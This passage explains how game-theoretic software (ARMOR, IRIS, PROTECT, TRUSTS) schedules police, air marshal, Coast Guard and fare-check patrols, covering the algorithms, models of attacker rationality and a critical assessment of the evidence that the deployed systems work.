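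Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people overestimate small probabilities, underestimate large ones and feel losses more keenly than gains. With the typical parameters they cite, a reward of 8 counts as about 6.2 and a penalty of 3 as about −5.9. Gate 1 is then worth about −0.9, even before adjusting the probabilities, although its expected payoff is positive.

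The new models fitted the players' choices better than perfect rationality did, and the defender did significantly better with the plan based on quantal response than with COBRA. In separate experiments, Yang and colleagues tested a variant that gives extra weight to the least guarded gate, reasoning that people are drawn to the option most likely to succeed. In some games this variant did significantly better than ordinary quantal response. It matters most when losing the least guarded target would badly hurt the defender.

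These results are good evidence about how people choose when they know the odds exactly. But the players did no surveillance, and someone picking a gate online for a small payment has little in common with a group that spends months planning an attack. Such a group would have time to check its calculations, so it might choose more accurately than the players and have a higher λ.

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, moved from modelling how people decide to limiting the damage from any mistake the attacker might make. One way is to require that the defender never lose more from a mistake than a set multiple of what the attacker loses. The version of the four-target example in which the defender loses 20 from a successful attack on target 2 shows why such a limit is useful. After the one-point shift of coverage that breaks the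 tie, an attacker who wrongly chooses target 2 causes the defender a loss about 64 times his own. With the wider margin, the ratio is about eight.

### How PROTECT uses quantal response

As far as its developers knew, PROTECT was the first security system in use to rely on quantal response. They had no record of terrorists' choices from which to estimate λ. Using Boston's payoffs, An and colleagues found that an attacker with λ = 0.5 picks targets almost at random, while one with λ = 4 almost always picks the same target. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour thought both extremes unreasonable and advised using a broad range, so the team chose values between 0.5 and 4.

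To pick one value from this range, they computed the best patrol plan for each of several assumed values of λ. They then calculated how well each plan would do on average if the attacker's true λ were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 4. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average. The figure is therefore a compromise that works tolerably well across the range, not a measurement of how rational terrorists are. Assuming a different range, or that careful attackers are more common than careless ones, could have produced a different number. An and colleagues called the choice of λ a complex issue and left it for future work.

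Quantal response also makes the best plan harder to compute. With a perfectly rational attacker, the defender only has to work out which target he will choose. With quantal response, every target has some chance of attack, and her expected payoff is

sum over all targets of (probability of attack × defender's expected payoff at that target)

Extra coverage at one target improves the defender's result if the attacker strikes there, but it also changes the probability of attack at every target. The resulting problem is non-convex, so a plan can be better than all similar plans without being the best overall. A method that improves a plan step by step could get stuck at such a plan. PROTECT uses the PASAQ algorithm, which approximates the curves in the problem with short straight segments so that standard optimization software can solve it. PASAQ guarantees an answer within a set margin of the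 best one.

In the original four-target example, this makes almost no difference. Against an attacker with λ = 1.5, the best coverages are 0.51, 0.32, 0.17 and 0, which give the defender an expected payoff of −2.37. The equilibrium coverages of 0.50, 0.32, 0.17 and 0 would give her −2.38.

The difference is much larger if the defender would lose 20 from a successful attack on target 2. Her expected payoff under the equilibrium plan is −2.44 against a perfectly rational attacker, but −5.07 against one with λ = 1.5, who attacks target 2 about 28 percent of the time. The best plan against the second attacker has coverages of about 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 and 0. It reduces the probability of an attack on target 2 to 3 percent and raises her expected payoff to −3.13. Against a perfectly rational attacker, this plan gives her −3.1, so she gives up about 0.6 in that case to gain about 1.9 in the other.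 If she can estimate λ, she can use quantal response to decide how wide a margin to leave around a tie.

### PROTECT's simulations

An and colleagues tested the λ = 1.5 plan in simulations of Boston harbour, with attackers whose λ ranged from 0 to 6. They compared it with the DOBSS plan for a perfectly rational attacker, with patrols spread evenly at random, and with a plan that assumed random attacks. The last two did well when the attacker chose at random, but became much worse as λ rose. The λ = 1.5 plan did better than the DOBSS plan for all λ from 0.5 to 4, the range the team considered realistic.

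An and colleagues do not claim that it did better at every value of λ they tested. The DOBSS plan is by definition the best against a perfectly rational attacker, so it must catch up as λ increases. In the four-target example, the two plans are equal at a λ of about 3. Above that the equilibrium plan is better, and against a perfectly rational attacker it gives the defender −2.44 rather than −2.51. Boston's payoffs are different, so the crossing point may be at a different λ there, but it exists for the same reason.

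Boat crews can't always follow the schedule, because the Coast Guard may call them away to other work. To simulate this, An and colleagues randomly changed the coverage of each target by up to 10 percentage points in one test and up to 20 in another, with 200 random samples in each. The attacker responded to the changed coverage. This time the λ = 1.5 plan did better than the DOBSS plan at every value of λ from 0 to 6, and its lead grew with the size of the changes.

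The DOBSS plan suffers more because it makes several targets equally bad for the defender to lose. If the coverage of each changes at random, at least one of them will probably get less than planned. With three tied targets, as in the four-target example, this happens seven times out of eight. A drop of ten percentage points at target 1 would raise the attacker's expected payoff there from 2.44 to 3.94. The λ = 1.5 plan usually has only one worst target, so a random change is less likely to reduce coverage where that would do the most harm.

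In another test, the attacker misjudged the coverage by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. This improved the defender's results under the λ = 1.5 plan, which surprised the researchers. They explain it with an example of two targets, where the defender expects a payoff of −2 if the first is attacked and −1 if the second is. An attacker who judges the coverage accurately strikes the first. If he overestimates the first target's coverage, he may switch to the second, which is better for the defender. If he underestimates it, he still strikes the first. Under the DOBSS plan, the attacker's errors mostly moved him from one tied target to another, so the defender's results stayed the same or became slightly worse.

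An and colleagues also added random errors to the attacker's payoffs, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Both plans did better with the errors than without them, and the λ = 1.5 plan stayed ahead. The improvement follows from the zero-sum design, since an attacker whose payoffs no longer exactly match the defender's losses will often choose an attack that hurts her less.

The payoff test is weaker evidence than it looks because it did not vary the defender's payoffs. In Boston, the same analysts estimated the payoffs for both sides. If they had undervalued a pier, they would have misjudged both the Coast Guard's loss and the terrorist's gain, and this is the kind of error that hurts the defender most in the four-target example. All the simulations also assume that the attacker follows quantal response with some value of λ. They show that the plan still works when the guess about λ is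 wrong, but they don't test it against an attacker who chooses targets in another way.

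## Computing schedules that crews can carry out

After analysts set the payoffs and choose a model of the attacker, the software must produce orders for particular crews. This is difficult mainly because there are so many possible orders. The air marshals have far more than the 2,401 schedules possible for two dog teams at the airport. Jain and colleagues tested the algorithm behind IRIS on a week of flights between the United States and one region of the world. There were 2,416 legal tours, and the number of ways to pick 100 of them has 180 digits.

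The textbook way to solve a game starts with a table that has a row for every possible schedule. The air marshals have too many possible schedules for any computer to store that table, so the USC group developed algorithms that solve the game without building the full table.

### Several types of attacker

For each target, the method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 finds the defender's best mixed strategy among those that make that target the attacker's best choice. The defender then uses whichever of these strategies gives her the highest expected utility. Finding each strategy requires solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly.

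With several attacker types, each step has to fix every type's choice of target at once. With four types and ten targets, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, and each needs its own linear program.

DOBSS, the algorithm that ARMOR used at first, keeps the types apart. It can do so because the defender's expected payoff is just the weighted sum of her payoffs against each type. For every type and target, DOBSS has one variable that equals 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 if it doesn't. Four types and ten targets need 40 such variables. A condition for each of them makes sure that the attacker chooses well:

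0 ≤ v − (expected payoff at target t) ≤ (1 − a) × Z

Here v is the most that this type of attacker can get, a is the variable for target t, and Z is a very large number. The left side means that no target is worth more than v to him. If he attacks target t, the right side becomes zero, so that target must be worth exactly v. Otherwise, the right side is too large to have any effect. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no choices with ordinary quantities. Standard software can solve these too, but the time it takes is hard to predict.

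DOBSS lists every assignment of patrol units to targets. ERASER-C, which Jain and colleagues describe as the solver in both ARMOR and IRIS by 2010, replaces that list with one coverage probability per target. ORIGAMI, which enlarges the attack set one target at a time, also uses coverage probabilities, but it can't handle several attacker types or tours.

Jain and colleagues compared the three methods on randomly generated games. The table gives average run times in seconds.

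| Game | One linear program per combination | DOBSS | ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, 1 patrol unit, 1 attacker type | 4.89 | 13.84 | 0.67 |
| 15 targets, 5 patrol units, 1 attacker type | 3.06 | 11.74 | 0.04 |
| 10 targets, 1 patrol unit, 4 attacker types | 5,138 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

DOBSS was slower than the older method when there was only one type of attacker. With four types, the minimum the airport police had asked for, the older method took almost an hour and a half and DOBSS took half a second.

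### Tours and impossible coverage

An air marshal guards every flight on his tour, which must start and end in his home city. ERASER-C therefore takes as input a list of legal tours and the number of marshals at each office. It gives each tour a probability, and the coverage of a flight is the sum of the probabilities of the tours that include it.

Jain and colleagues show why this matters with an example of one marshal and three flights. The marshal has two legal tours, flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. A defender might want to cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered. This coverage adds up to one marshal, but no schedule can achieve it because both tours include flight 2. Flying each tour half the time gives flights 1 and 3 the intended coverage, but it also puts the marshal on flight 2 every time.

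The largest test involved 2,571 flights and up to 500 marshals, and ERASER-C solved every game in under 15 minutes. The smallest, with 873 flights and 100 marshals, took 3.65 minutes on average. The flights were real, but the researchers had to invent the payoffs and the number of marshals because the true figures are secret. There were also only about as many tours as flights, so the marshals had few ways to combine flights. If tours could include four or five flights, the number of tours would grow very fast, and ERASER-C requires the full list.

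ERASER-C can also produce coverage probabilities that the units cannot jointly achieve. Suppose two patrol units guard four targets. One route covers A and B, another B and C, a third A and C, and a fourth only D. If each route has a probability of one half, the probabilities add up to the two available units, and A, B and C get full coverage while D gets half. These numbers satisfy all of ERASER-C's conditions. But guarding A, B and C at the same time takes both units, so no schedule can always cover those three and also cover D half the time.

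When every tour is a single flight out from one city and a single flight back, any probabilities that satisfy the conditions correspond to a real plan. IRIS began with international flights, whose tours probably came close to this pattern. Longer tours need a method that works with complete schedules.

### Adding schedules only when they help

Xu points out that a defender protecting n targets can achieve any feasible coverage by mixing at most n + 1 schedules. For 2,571 flights, that means at most 2,572 schedules, but the defender has to find the right ones among a number of possible schedules that has well over a hundred digits.

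Column generation starts with a few schedules and adds others only if they would improve the plan. In the four-target example, suppose the targets now lie in a ring and one boat can guard any two neighbours on a single patrol. The possible routes are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1.

The computer might start with only routes 4–1 and 2–3. Under the best plan using these two, the patrol takes the first 58 percent of the time and the second 42 percent, and the attacker's expected payoff is 1.35. In the equilibrium of this reduced game, he strikes target 1 with probability 42 percent and target 2 with probability 58 percent.

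The next step is to find the single route that would do best against those attacks, which is 1–2 because it guards both targets. Adding this route lets the defender reduce the attacker's expected payoff to 0.63. The attacker now divides his attacks between targets 1 and 3. These are on opposite sides of the ring, so no route guards both, and the one route still missing, 3–4, would do no better against him than the routes the defender already has. The search can therefore stop, having found the best plan without adding 3–4 to the game.

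When the number of possible routes is astronomical, leaving out nearly all of them makes the problem manageable. ASPEN, which the USC group published in 2010, does this for air marshals using column generation. The air marshal game is not zero-sum, so the algorithm has to consider each target the attacker might choose separately. It saves time by ruling out targets that can't lead to a better result than the best one found so far.

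### Which games are hard

Each round of column generation must find the best single schedule against a given set of attacks, which means giving every target a weight and choosing the schedule that guards the greatest total weight. Xu proves that a fast method for this task always yields a fast method for the whole security game, and vice versa. So if the scheduling task is hard, no other algorithm for the game can avoid that difficulty.

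How hard a schedule is to compute depends on what a patrol unit can do. "Fast" in the table means the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of targets. No known method solves NP-hard problems fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Setting in Xu's paper | What the best single schedule involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at LAX | Picking the roads with the largest weights | Fast |
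| Officers who can each guard only certain targets | Matching officers to targets | Fast |
| Boats escorting ferries | Finding the best paths through space and time | Fast |
| Air marshals on tours | Choosing tours that together cover the most weight | NP-hard in general |
| Passenger screening | Dividing limited equipment among screening teams | NP-hard in general |

In 2010, Dmytro Korzhyk, Vincent Conitzer and Ronald Parr showed when problems like the air marshals' become hard to solve. If the units are interchangeable, the defender can find her best strategy in polynomial time as long as no tour includes more than two targets. The problem is NP-hard if tours can include three targets, or if they include at most two but the units differ in which tours they can take.

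Tours of three flights make the problem hard because scheduling them involves solving a well-known puzzle. To find out whether ten marshals, each flying one three-flight tour, can guard all 30 flights in a region, the defender has to look for ten tours that share no flights. If each tour had two flights, she would only have to pair flights, which a computer can do quickly.

These results are about the worst case over all possible payoffs, and a particular game can be much easier. In Xu's example, a street joins every pair of corners, and a guard at a corner watches every street that meets there. With arbitrary weights on the streets, finding the best corners to guard is NP-hard. But if all the streets are equally valuable, the defender can do no better than choose corners at random.

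### When a simple method is good enough

An agency may not need the best possible plan. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies greedy algorithms, which assign patrols step by step wherever the immediate gain is greatest, without revising earlier choices. In the paper's game, an administrator sends officers to places where people might break a rule and fines those who are caught. Computing the administrator's best strategy is NP-hard, but the greedy algorithms always achieve at least half of its value. With one extra officer, they do at least as well as the best strategy does without that officer, so an agency with 20 officers could hire a 21st instead of computing the best strategy.

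This result is useful for parking enforcement, which Jalota and colleagues use as their case study, but it doesn't carry over directly to terrorism. Offenders in their model decide whether to break the rules at their current location, whereas a terrorist compares all the targets and picks the weakest. Jalota and colleagues also find that a natural greedy algorithm can be arbitrarily far from the best plan when there are general constraints on where officers can go. Air marshals' tours are such a constraint, so a greedy method isn't guaranteed to come close to the best plan for them.

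### Boat routes in Boston harbour

The first version of PROTECT treated every target in the harbour as a separate stop and let boats travel from any target to almost any other. This was very flexible, but it would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets. It also did not account for a crew's ability to watch several nearby targets at once, and the Coast Guard felt it micromanaged the crews.

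An and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring targets into the nine patrol areas. Each patrol starts at the base area, moves only between adjacent areas and returns to base within a time limit. Crews that carry out longer, more effective activities have time to visit fewer areas.

Even with nine areas, the number of routes grows quickly with the time limit. PROTECT reduces it in two ways. The first is to merge routes that give the same protection. In An and colleagues' example, a crew could inspect the base area thoroughly, take a quick look at area 2 and take another quick look at the base area on its return. It could also take the quick look at the base area first and inspect it thoroughly after visiting area 2. The model counts only the most effective activity in each area, so it treats the two routes as a single option.

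The second way is to discard any route that is never better than some other route. PROTECT drops a patrol that takes only quick looks at the base area and area 2, because the merged option protects the base area better and area 2 equally well. It keeps a patrol that takes quick looks at all three areas, because that is the only one of these that protects the target in area 3.

The software can generate the reduced set of routes without first listing every route. It starts with patrols that visit as many areas as possible and do the shortest activities in each, then works towards patrols that visit fewer areas and do more in each. For patrols limited to 90 minutes, the reduced version took 11 seconds and 20 megabytes of memory, while the full version took 30 seconds and 540 megabytes. The full version could not handle longer patrols because its computing requirements grew exponentially.

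Merging loses some information. It ignores second visits to an area, although a boat that passes a pier again ten minutes after inspecting it might still deter an attacker. An and colleagues judged the extra protection too small to be worth the computing time. They had in mind patrols of only about an hour, so two visits to the same area would be close together.

After PASAQ computes the best probabilities for the merged options, PROTECT turns each option back into actual routes. If an option has a probability of 12 percent and stands for four routes, each route gets 3 percent. Equal shares make it hardest for an observer to guess the order in which a boat will visit the areas, though any other division would give the same coverage in the model.

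### Targets that move

Protecting the Staten Island ferries in New York is a different problem, because a patrol boat has to be near a ferry at the right moment. In 2013, Fei Fang, Albert Jiang and Milind Tambe developed a method for escorting ferries. The usual approach to such problems, according to Xu, is to divide the water into a limited number of positions and the day into short steps. A boat's speed limits which positions it can reach by the next step, and its schedule is a path through a grid of places and times.

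A boat that can go forward, go back or stay where it is at each of 30 steps has 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible paths, which is far too many to list. Instead of assigning a probability to each path, the defender can assign one to each move, such as going from position 4 to position 5 at step 12. With ten positions, there are at most 900 of these moves. The only requirement is that the probability of arriving at a position at any step equals the probability of leaving it at the next.

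Problems of this kind are called network flow problems, and computers can solve even large ones quickly. But Xu and his co-authors had earlier studied a version of the game with moving targets in which finding the best single schedule is NP-hard. The grid is an approximation, because real ferries and attackers don't move in steps. A finer grid is more accurate but makes the problem take longer to solve.

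### From probabilities to a weekly schedule

The computer turns a mixed strategy into a schedule by a random draw. With one patrol unit, it picks a target according to the coverage probabilities. With several, it also has to avoid sending two units to the same place. Suppose two units guard four targets with coverage probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One way to draw a schedule is to lay these numbers end to end along a line of length 2, choose a random point in the first half, and take the targets found at that point and at the point a distance of 1 further along. This guards targets 1 and 2 together 40 percent of the time, targets 1 and 3 together 40 percent, and targets 2 and 4 together 20 percent, which gives each target the right coverage.

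The draw also creates a pattern, because target 1 never has a guard when target 4 does. An attacker who can see one target on the day could exploit this. Other mixtures of pairs give the same coverage and reveal less. In the basic model, the attacker knows only the probabilities, so these mixtures are all equivalent.

At LAX, the schedule appears in a spreadsheet with a row for each hour and a column for each terminal. Jain and colleagues say officers accepted it quickly because they were used to spreadsheets. Before ARMOR draws a schedule, officers can force a checkpoint at a particular place and time, forbid one, or require at least one. The researchers meant these options for exceptional cases, such as a road closure or a tip from an informant. If an officer's choices lead to a checkpoint that has a very low probability in the game's solution, ARMOR displays an alert, and the officer can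 change the restrictions or edit the schedule directly.

Frequent changes to the schedule would undermine the strategy. In the four-target example, suppose a commander sends the patrol to target 4 one day in ten, on days the attacker can't predict. Coverage of the other three targets falls by a tenth, and the attacker's best expected payoff rises from 2.44 to 3.20. If the attacker can identify those days, he can strike target 1 on one of them without risk and gain 10.

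Redrawing a schedule can do similar damage. Both ARMOR and IRIS let officers draw again from the same probabilities, which is harmless if their reason is unrelated to how the schedule looks. But officers who keep drawing until the result looks random would bring back the habits that the software was supposed to remove. Jain and colleagues report that officers rarely redraw and that the LAX police chose not to change ARMOR's schedules. The researchers take this as a sign that the officers thought highly of the schedules, though accepting a finished schedule is also less work than changing it.

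The LAX officers objected to the first dog schedules, which specified the patrols in great detail, and the boat crews in Boston had the same complaint about the first version of PROTECT. The LAX officers responded better to a later version that left them some freedom to deal with whatever came up. In theory, this freedom is a drawback, because a handler who decides where in the terminal to walk may fall into a routine. But a detailed schedule that officers resent or ignore offers even less protection.

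Users in Boston had a different worry, that PROTECT's schedules did not look random, because one patrol area kept coming up. An and colleagues found that this area's value was about ten times that of the areas crews rarely visited, so the software was right to send boats there more often. Users had also expected patrols to start at every hour, but in a 60-day test none started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m.

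The missing hours were to be expected by chance. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start in any of 24 hours, the probability that a given hour never comes up is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8 percent. On average, 1.9 of the 24 hours will be missing, close to the two that the users had found. The researchers had to prepare a briefing on probability and sampling for people with no background in mathematics. They concluded that users would not have trusted the model without such explanations.

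### Interrupted patrols

All these methods assume that crews can follow their schedules, but on the Los Angeles Metro they usually couldn't. Passengers must buy a ticket, but no gates stop those who don't, so sheriff's deputies check fares on the trains and in the stations. The USC group built TRUSTS to schedule these checks, treating riders who might dodge the fare as the attackers. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that interruptions kept deputies from following four of the first five schedules they tried.

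A deputy who stopped to write a single citation could miss the next train on the schedule, and the remaining instructions then referred to trains and stations she could no longer reach in time. TRUSTS had no instructions for this situation, so deputies often abandoned the whole schedule. Earlier research had looked for patrol plans that still worked tolerably well if crews failed to carry out a small part of them. But those plans didn't tell a crew what to do after an interruption, and interruptions were normal on the Metro.

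The new version uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. On the Metro, a state is essentially a place and a time, such as a certain station at 9:00. The actions are to stay and check fares or to board a train. An action usually leads to the state the planner intended, but there is some chance of a delay. A solution gives an instruction for every state, including those a team would reach only if something went wrong.

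To find the best solution, Delle Fave and colleagues use the same idea as for the ferries. They choose a probability for each move from one state to another, and require the probability of reaching a state to equal the probability of leaving it. But here the defender controls only the action, and the state it leads to is random. If a team tries to travel to another station and succeeds 90 percent of the time, 90 percent of the probability flows to the new station and 10 percent stays at the old one.

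These probabilities also determine what a team should do in each state. Suppose that under the best plan, a team is at a certain station at 9:00 with probability 0.4, made up of 0.3 for boarding the next train and 0.1 for staying. Any team there at 9:00 should then board with probability 0.75, whether it arrived as planned or is still there because of an arrest.

This method is exact only if the payoffs from separate moves can be added together. On the Metro this isn't quite true, because two teams might check the same rider, who can pay only one fine. Delle Fave and colleagues solve an easier version in which the rider pays twice, which gives an upper limit on revenue. In simulations of four Metro lines, the resulting patrols always brought in more than 99 percent of that limit. Double checks were therefore too rare to affect revenue much, as expected when a few teams are spread over a line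 with tens of thousands of riders a day.

The teams also have to act independently of one another. If one team is dealing with an emergency, it would sometimes be better to send another to take its place. But a plan that allowed for this would need a separate instruction for every combination of places where the teams might be, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of teams. Delle Fave and colleagues say that computing such plans efficiently is an open problem. The loss from teams not covering for each other is probably small for fare checks, but it could be much larger if the second team were needed to guard a likely target of a terrorist attack.

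The computer makes the random draws in advance and stores a set of schedules in a phone app, since deputies can't be expected to draw random numbers on a station platform. At the start of a shift, the app shows a schedule that assumes no interruptions. After an interruption, the deputy enters her location, and the app selects a new schedule that starts from that place and time. In a 21-day field trial, deputies often used these replacement schedules.

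## What evaluations of the deployed systems found

Suppose an airport can expect one terrorist attack every 20 years and starts using new patrol software. The chance of ten years without an attack is 61 percent if the software does nothing and 78 percent if it halves the rate of attacks. After ten years without an attack, someone who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the software works at only 56 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 118 years without an attack.

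An attack would also be weak evidence about whether the software works. With the same assumed rates, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 39 percent if the software does nothing and 22 percent if it halves the risk. In November 2013, six years after ARMOR went into service, a gunman killed a Transportation Security Administration officer at LAX. To judge whether ARMOR deserves blame for the shooting or credit for limiting the harm, an evaluator would need to know where its schedule had sent patrols that morning and whether other positions would have changed the outcome.

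Jain and colleagues explain why they didn't run a trial at the airport that alternated between the old schedules and the new ones. It would have to last six months to a year, and during that time the number of travellers, the economy, world politics and the attackers would all have to stay the same. An attacker who watched for months would also learn a blend of the two schedules, and would respond to it differently than to either one alone.

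*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) also raises an ethical objection. If the police believe that a system protects people, they can hardly switch it off on alternate days to test it. Taylor and colleagues contrast this with credit card fraud, where banks have advantages that airports lack. Attacks are frequent, a bank can usually tell afterwards which transactions were fraudulent, and it can try several detection methods on the same live data.

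### Kinds of evidence

Taylor and colleagues, who belong to the group that built ARMOR, start from the premise that a security system should reduce the number of attacks and the damage they do, at an acceptable cost. Since nobody can observe most of this directly, evaluators must use substitutes, such as the number of weapons found or the effort needed to plan an attack. Their framework sorts the available tests into six types.

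| Type of test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical analysis | Comparing schedules within the game model | Only as good as the model's assumptions |
| Computer simulation | Simulated attacks on a detailed copy of the site | Brings in assumptions of its own |
| Laboratory study | Paid players choose targets | Players are not terrorists |
| Natural experiment | Counting weapons found at checkpoints | Nobody knows how many got through |
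| Situated study | A "red team" of security staff probes the real defences | Expensive, risky and hard to repeat |
| Expert opinion | Reviews by security specialists | Seldom yields numbers, and experts differ |

The framework rates game-theoretic analysis as highly accurate and red teams as low in accuracy. Taylor and colleagues use "accuracy" partly to mean precision and repeatability. A calculation gives the same answer every time, whereas a single mock attack may go well or badly by luck. But precision doesn't help if the analysis addresses the wrong question, and they recommend combining as many types of test as possible.

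Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because it requires counting attacks that never happened. One proposal is to let the game's attacker stay home or strike somewhere else. That would give an estimate of deterrence, but an estimate produced by the model could not confirm the model. Taylor and colleagues also count driving an attacker to another target as a success for ARMOR at LAX. This is reasonable for an airport police chief, but a federal agency responsible for hundreds of airports would want to know where the attacker went.

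By 2010, the evidence on ARMOR included mathematical analysis, the laboratory experiments with human players, checkpoint records and expert opinion. Taylor and colleagues judge it strong enough to prefer ARMOR to hand-made or uniformly random schedules. They admit that none of it measured deterrence, the system's financial cost, or any congestion and delays it caused.

### Checkpoint records at LAX

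The airport police gave the researchers records of violations found at vehicle checkpoints. Jain and colleagues compare the period from April 17, 2006 to July 31, 2007, just before ARMOR was introduced, with the year 2008. Officers found 4 drug-related offences in the first period and 30 in the second. The first period was three and a half months longer, so the monthly rate rose almost tenfold. The comparison leaves out the last five months of 2007, when ARMOR was in use.

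An increase of this size is very unlikely to be chance, but ARMOR was not the only thing that changed. Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints varied. According to Taylor and colleagues, before ARMOR the police ran a single checkpoint each day and left it in the same place all day. Afterwards, a larger security budget allowed them to run several checkpoints, which they moved during the day. With more checkpoints, the police stop more cars and so find more drugs, whatever method they use to place the checkpoints.

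The comparison requires the number of offences per vehicle inspected. If officers at ARMOR's checkpoints inspected 285,589 vehicles at a steady pace up to January 2009, they found very roughly one drug offence for every 7,000 vehicles in 2008. The articles give no vehicle count for the earlier period, so it is impossible to tell whether officers were catching a larger share of the drivers they stopped or simply stopping more drivers.

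Even with that number, the records would be hard to interpret. A checkpoint finds fewer drugs over time if it deters smugglers, but more if it catches them by surprise. A rise in offences could therefore mean better detection, weaker deterrence or more smuggling. Drug couriers are also a poor stand-in for terrorists, because they drive to the airport for their own reasons and may never have thought about which road has a checkpoint.

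The police also supplied a list of the seven stops that turned up firearms in January 2009. In one, on January 9, officers found 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle, some loaded. They made no arrest in three of the seven stops. Taylor and colleagues write that potential attackers seem to be "caught at a high rate", which goes well beyond the evidence. Neither article says that any of these drivers planned an attack. The rate also can't be calculated because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints.

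They do suggest a better use of such records. If the checkpoints caught more suspects after ARMOR arrived, while other security measures at the airport caught no more than before, the new schedules would be a more likely explanation than a general rise in crime. Researchers could not make this comparison because the police treat the arrest statistics as sensitive. Even with the statistics, the comparison would not have separated the effect of the schedules from that of the extra checkpoints.

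### Endorsements and continued use

James Butts, the director of the airport police at LAX, said ARMOR "makes travelers safer". His assistant chief, Erroll Southers, told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. A team of Israeli transportation security experts concluded that ARMOR was a key part of the airport's defences, and the City of Los Angeles sent the researchers letters of commendation.

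Such opinions have some value, because experienced officers would probably notice if a schedule kept leaving an important terminal exposed. They are less useful for judging how much the software helps, because Butts and Southers were speaking publicly about a system their own department had chosen, at a time when its security budget had grown. Taylor and colleagues accept that endorsements can't quantify ARMOR's benefit.

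Jain and colleagues consider the adoption and continued use of ARMOR and IRIS perhaps the most conclusive evidence in the systems' favour. Perrault and colleagues report that internal evaluations led the LAX police to keep ARMOR for ten years. Such long use is some evidence in ARMOR's favour, because an agency that drops a tool after a few months has probably found something wrong with it. But the police had other reasons to keep ARMOR. It cost little and saved officers the work of drawing up schedules by hand, as would a program that chose terminals with equal probability.

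### Three dog teams against six

In simulations, ARMOR's optimized schedules did better with three dog teams than schedules giving every terminal equal odds did with six. Jain and colleagues calculated the defender's expected payoff using the airport's own game models for the dog patrols. On average over four games, six teams with equal odds scored −1.47, while three optimized teams scored 1.11, five scored 3.38 and six scored 4.41.

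The four-target example gives a similar result. One patrol unit with the best coverage holds the attacker's expected payoff to 2.44, while two units that divide their time equally hold it to 2.5. So a good schedule is quite plausibly worth as much as doubling the number of patrols.

This is only true if the model is right. The simulated attacker has the same payoffs that the software used to plan the patrols, and he chooses as the software expects. With the same number of teams, the optimized schedule can't score lower than the alternative in such a comparison, because the software chose it for having the highest score. The simulation still measures how large the advantage is under those assumptions.

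A mistake in the target values can reverse the result. If target 4 is really worth 6 to both sides instead of 2, the defender loses 6 with the single optimized unit, because that unit never guards the target. With two units that divide their time equally, her expected loss is still 2.5. An agency that halved its patrols because the software made them twice as efficient would be relying heavily on its analysts to have valued the targets correctly.

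The choice of schedules for comparison also makes ARMOR look better. Jain and colleagues compare it with a schedule that gives every target equal odds and with versions of the old rotation, but not with a simple schedule weighted by value. Nobody who knew the airport would send dogs to a quiet terminal as often as to the busiest one. In the four-target example, the attacker's expected payoff is 6.25 under equal coverage, 3.18 under coverage in proportion to the targets' values, and 2.44 under the best coverage. About four fifths of the improvement therefore comes from weighting the patrols by value, which a police sergeant could do by hand with a table of random numbers.

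For the air marshals, the gap was smaller. In the largest test on a week of real flights, with invented payoffs, a uniform schedule achieved 81 percent of the optimized schedule's score. That percentage has no fixed meaning, because adding ten points to every payoff would bring the two scores closer in percentage terms without changing any player's choices. In some of the checkpoint games, optimized and uniform schedules scored the same. This happened when the police faced only one type of attacker and two or three checkpoints were enough to deter him.

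In one of their further checks on the model, Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the defender's loss from every successful attack. The recommended schedules did not change with one or three checkpoints, and changed only slightly with two. Taylor and colleagues present this as some evidence that ARMOR is robust. But the test is easy to pass, because the defender's losses don't affect the best coverage in the simpler games that ORIGAMI solves. It also left the attacker's payoffs unchanged, and errors in those matter more.

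Taylor and colleagues ran a more informative check, on how the attacker breaks ties. They ran the dog-patrol model 161 times for each number of teams, letting the attacker break ties in the defender's favour (as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes), at random or against her. The defender's average payoff was similar in all three cases. The assumption that ties favour the defender therefore seems to have mattered little at LAX, although an average can hide a few games in which it mattered a lot.

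The same calculations showed that each additional dog team raised the expected payoff by about the same amount. Police could use this result in a budget meeting, since it shows no point at which another team stops being worth having. But it depends on the same payoffs as the rest of the model and doesn't measure whether the dogs would find a bomb.

### Boston before and after PROTECT

The Coast Guard evaluated PROTECT itself and allowed An and coauthors, some of whom were Coast Guard personnel, to publish parts of the evaluation. As far as they knew, this was the first publication of real patrol data from before and after the introduction of a security game.

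The data are counts of visits to each patrol area on each day of the week. Before PROTECT, boats went out much more on the fifth day and much less on the second. The ranking of the areas by visits also changed from day to day, so crews sometimes visited a valuable area less often than a minor one. After PROTECT, patrols no longer dropped on the second day, and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week.

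This is good evidence that the crews followed the new schedules and that a weekly pattern disappeared. An attacker who had spotted the quiet day would have lost an advantage. But this is not evidence that the game theory added anything, since a simple lottery weighted by each area's value would also have removed the quiet day and favoured the valuable areas.

The patrol counts don't allow a finer comparison either. An and colleagues blurred the vertical axis of the graphs for security reasons, so readers can see the shape of the pattern but not the number of patrols. The Coast Guard also merged targets into fewer, larger patrol areas while introducing PROTECT, so the lines on the two graphs don't represent the same areas.

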